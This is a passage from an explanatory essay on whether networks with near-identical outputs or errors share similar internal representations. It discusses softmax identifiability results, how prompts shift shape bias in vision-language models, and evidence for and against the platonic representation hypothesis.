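Real networks rarely have exactly the same outputs, so it matters whether nearly equal outputs imply similar representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied this for models that use a softmax to turn class scores into probabilities.

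According to a known result, if two models assign the same probability to every label for every input, their last layers before the readout can differ only by an invertible linear map. The complete output probabilities would then determine everything that can be linearly decoded from that layer.

The result requires that the activity and the readout weights use all the available dimensions, which is possible only if there are more labels than dimensions. ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers in its last layer before the readout but only 1,000 labels. Its probabilities depend on differences between the label scores, which can vary in at most 999 dimensions. The activity can therefore change in at least 1,049 independent directions without affecting the output. ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers in the corresponding layer, so the result could apply to it.

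The guarantee fails when the outputs are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues consider networks in which the pictures of each class form a cluster. One network might place trucks between cars and ships, and another might place them between cars and horses. If the readout weights are large enough, both networks assign almost all the probability to the truck class when shown a truck. Their outputs are then nearly the same, although no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

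In a simulation, researchers measured the difference between two models' outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. When they increased the length of the readout weights from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity of the models' internal representations, on a scale where 1 means linearly equivalent, never rose above 0.001.

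The truck example also occurs in real networks. Two ResNet-18s, trained on small photographs from ten classes, had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but placed trucks between different neighbours. Their representations had a similarity of 0.55. This case is less extreme than the simulation because the networks' outputs were not nearly identical (the divergence was about 1.1), and they may well have made different errors. Their representations also had only two dimensions, which restricts how the clusters can be arranged.

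Nielsen and colleagues then define a different distance between outputs, based on the logarithms of the probabilities, which makes it sensitive to differences in the probabilities of very unlikely labels. If this distance is at most *ε* and the representation has *M* dimensions, the dissimilarity between representations is at most 2*Mε*. This bound is weak in practice. For a layer with 768 dimensions, *ε* would have to be below 1/1,536 for the bound to be informative, and the distance between the two ResNet-18s was about 1.55.

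Still, the theorem suggests that researchers lose useful evidence when they record only a network's top answer. The probabilities the network gives to unlikely labels show more about how it arranges the classes. Difficult pictures may also help reveal this arrangement, because the network is more likely to place a distorted truck near a neighbouring class.

### Changing the errors with a prompt

A model's errors can also change while its weights and the images stay the same. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave cue-conflict images to vision-language models. In these models, a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, which a language model processes along with a written prompt.

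The neutral prompt asked which of the sixteen categories best described the image. Other prompts asked for the shape or the texture. The researchers also had a language model write new prompts, check the resulting shape bias and try again. By changing only the prompt, they varied the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49 and 72 per cent. The share of answers that matched either the shape or the texture hardly changed.

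The search for prompts used the same images as the test, so the full range of 23 points may not carry over to other pictures. But the prompts did change the answers to these pictures, and the encoder received only the picture. Its activity was therefore the same under every prompt, and the change in shape bias must have come from later processing. (The activity inside the language model does depend on the prompt, so not all of the model's internal representation stayed fixed.)

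Texture prompts could shift some of LLaVA-NeXT 7B's answers, but its output probabilities showed little sign of this flexibility. The model usually assigned nearly all the probability to one answer, and its two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture for only 17.7 per cent of pictures.

Gavrikov and colleagues also compared each vision-language model with its own encoder, which they tested by matching pictures directly with category names. The full model's shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below its encoder's to 7.4 points above it. The highest error consistency (kappa) between a model and its encoder was 0.787. The researchers say this leaves at least 20 per cent of decisions free to differ, but kappa isn't a share of decisions. If both named the shape in half of the pictures, a kappa of 0.787 would mean that one was right and the other wrong on about 11 per cent of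 them.

Instructions have a similar effect on people. Their shape bias fell from 96 to about 70 per cent when experimenters told them to ignore shape, a slightly larger change than in InternVL-Chat. So a 20-point gap in shape bias between two observers isn't enough to show that they represent shape differently, because they may have understood the question differently.

### Whether trained networks use this freedom

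One reply to the algebra is that training doesn't choose at random among the possible solutions. If training reliably leads to one kind of solution, networks that compute the same function might also have similar representations, and their errors would be better evidence about the geometry of those representations than the algebra alone implies.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, prove a strong version of this for deep linear networks placed between fixed linear layers. They use the same invertible-matrix argument to show that almost all the best solutions have mismatched representations. They then show that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, favours the matching ones. Adjusting the weights after small batches of data has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty for large gradients (the slopes that determine how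 far each weight moves).

The penalty discourages large hidden activity and large readout weights, much as weight noise does. In the example of the cat and the elephant, with equal noise in both outputs, the penalty would also rise by half after the first *Q*. Ziyin and Chuang prove that two networks of different widths and depths learn the same representation in every pair of layers, apart from rotation and scale. This holds even if one network receives an invertibly transformed version of the other's input.

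The proof assumes that the networks are linear and that their remaining errors are random noise unrelated to the input. Image classifiers don't meet these assumptions. Ziyin and Chuang point out that the result fails if the errors depend on the input, and a vision model's errors clearly do, since some pictures are much harder than others.

Experiments with ordinary networks give the reply some support. Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks of different widths on an artificial task, with twenty random starts for each width. Wider networks had more similar outputs and representations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews reports of similar representations in networks with different starting weights, architectures, training images and objectives. It also warns that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

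Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common measures of similarity give wider networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also favours deeper networks, because they have more pairs to try. To correct for both effects, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the images for one network, recalculated the similarity each time, and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced.

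After this correction, most of the evidence that larger models converge on the same overall geometry disappeared. The models still agreed on which images are each other's nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. This gives the reply some support, because an arbitrary *Q* could easily change the neighbours. But *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that the convergence is mainly local. It finds that larger models also converge on some of the global structure of how images relate to one another, but that convergence at both scales weakens when the comparison requires the distances to match more closely.

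*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) compared thousands of recurrent networks trained on memory and decision-making tasks. Networks that performed equally well on the same task could develop very different internal solutions. The networks weren't vision models, and equal performance is a weaker condition than identical errors. A closer test would be to train many vision models on the same photographs, select pairs that give nearly the same answers to cue-conflict images and anagrams, and compare their internal activity.
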